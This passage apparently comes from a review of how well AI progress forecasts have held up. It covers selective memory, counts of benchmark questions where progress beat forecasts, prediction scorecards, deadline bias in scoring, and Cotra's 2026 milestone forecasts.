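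Badly defined questions caused fewer large errors, but they make it hard to tell what counts as success. For example, it is still unclear what "beaten" meant for FrontierMath or what "solved" meant for mathematics.

Selective memory also distorts the record. Kokotajlo first became known for a 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which predicted the following years so well that Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* compares it to a slightly garbled history. OpenAI hired him the next year. It is harder to name people who wrote equally detailed essays that turned out wrong. Similarly, the news covers an AI doing something experts gave a 2% chance, but not the many unlikely things that didn't happen.

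Counting every question in a set of forecasts partly corrects for selective memory. Steinhardt's contest, the 2022 tournament and the AI Digest survey together contain 13 questions about AI test results. Progress beat the median forecast or the odds in nine, fell short in two and roughly matched the forecast in two. One shortfall was in resistance to images altered to fool a classifier, where safety researchers had hoped for more progress. MATH and a general-knowledge test called MMLU each appear twice, so the count overstates the evidence, but selective memory can't explain all of the pattern.

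Lists of predictions without probabilities are less useful, because a hit rate is hard to judge without knowing how bold the predictions were. *State of AI Report* (2026), an annual review, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It finds three major predictions on track, two open, two too early to grade, and one, that openly available models would fade, clearly wrong.

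Deadlines also bias which forecasts can be scored. A forecast for 2040 can prove too slow before then, as the Millennium Prize forecast did, but nobody can show that it was too fast until 2040. Nearly all the long-range forecasts that can be scored today will therefore look too cautious. The boldest forecasts, which put AGI or a superhuman researcher in 2027, can be checked within about a year.

Most of the questions also concern tasks that are easy to specify and score, and AI does best at those. Cotra's January 2026 forecasts included some tasks that are harder to specify and score. She made ten forecasts, giving five an 80% chance and five a 20% chance, so she expected about five to come true by the end of the year. By mid-August three or four had, depending on how strictly one reads them, and she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. It was furthest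 ahead of her predictions in mathematics. She thought AI was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests from start to finish, including finding a venue, negotiating with caterers and keeping track of who was coming.
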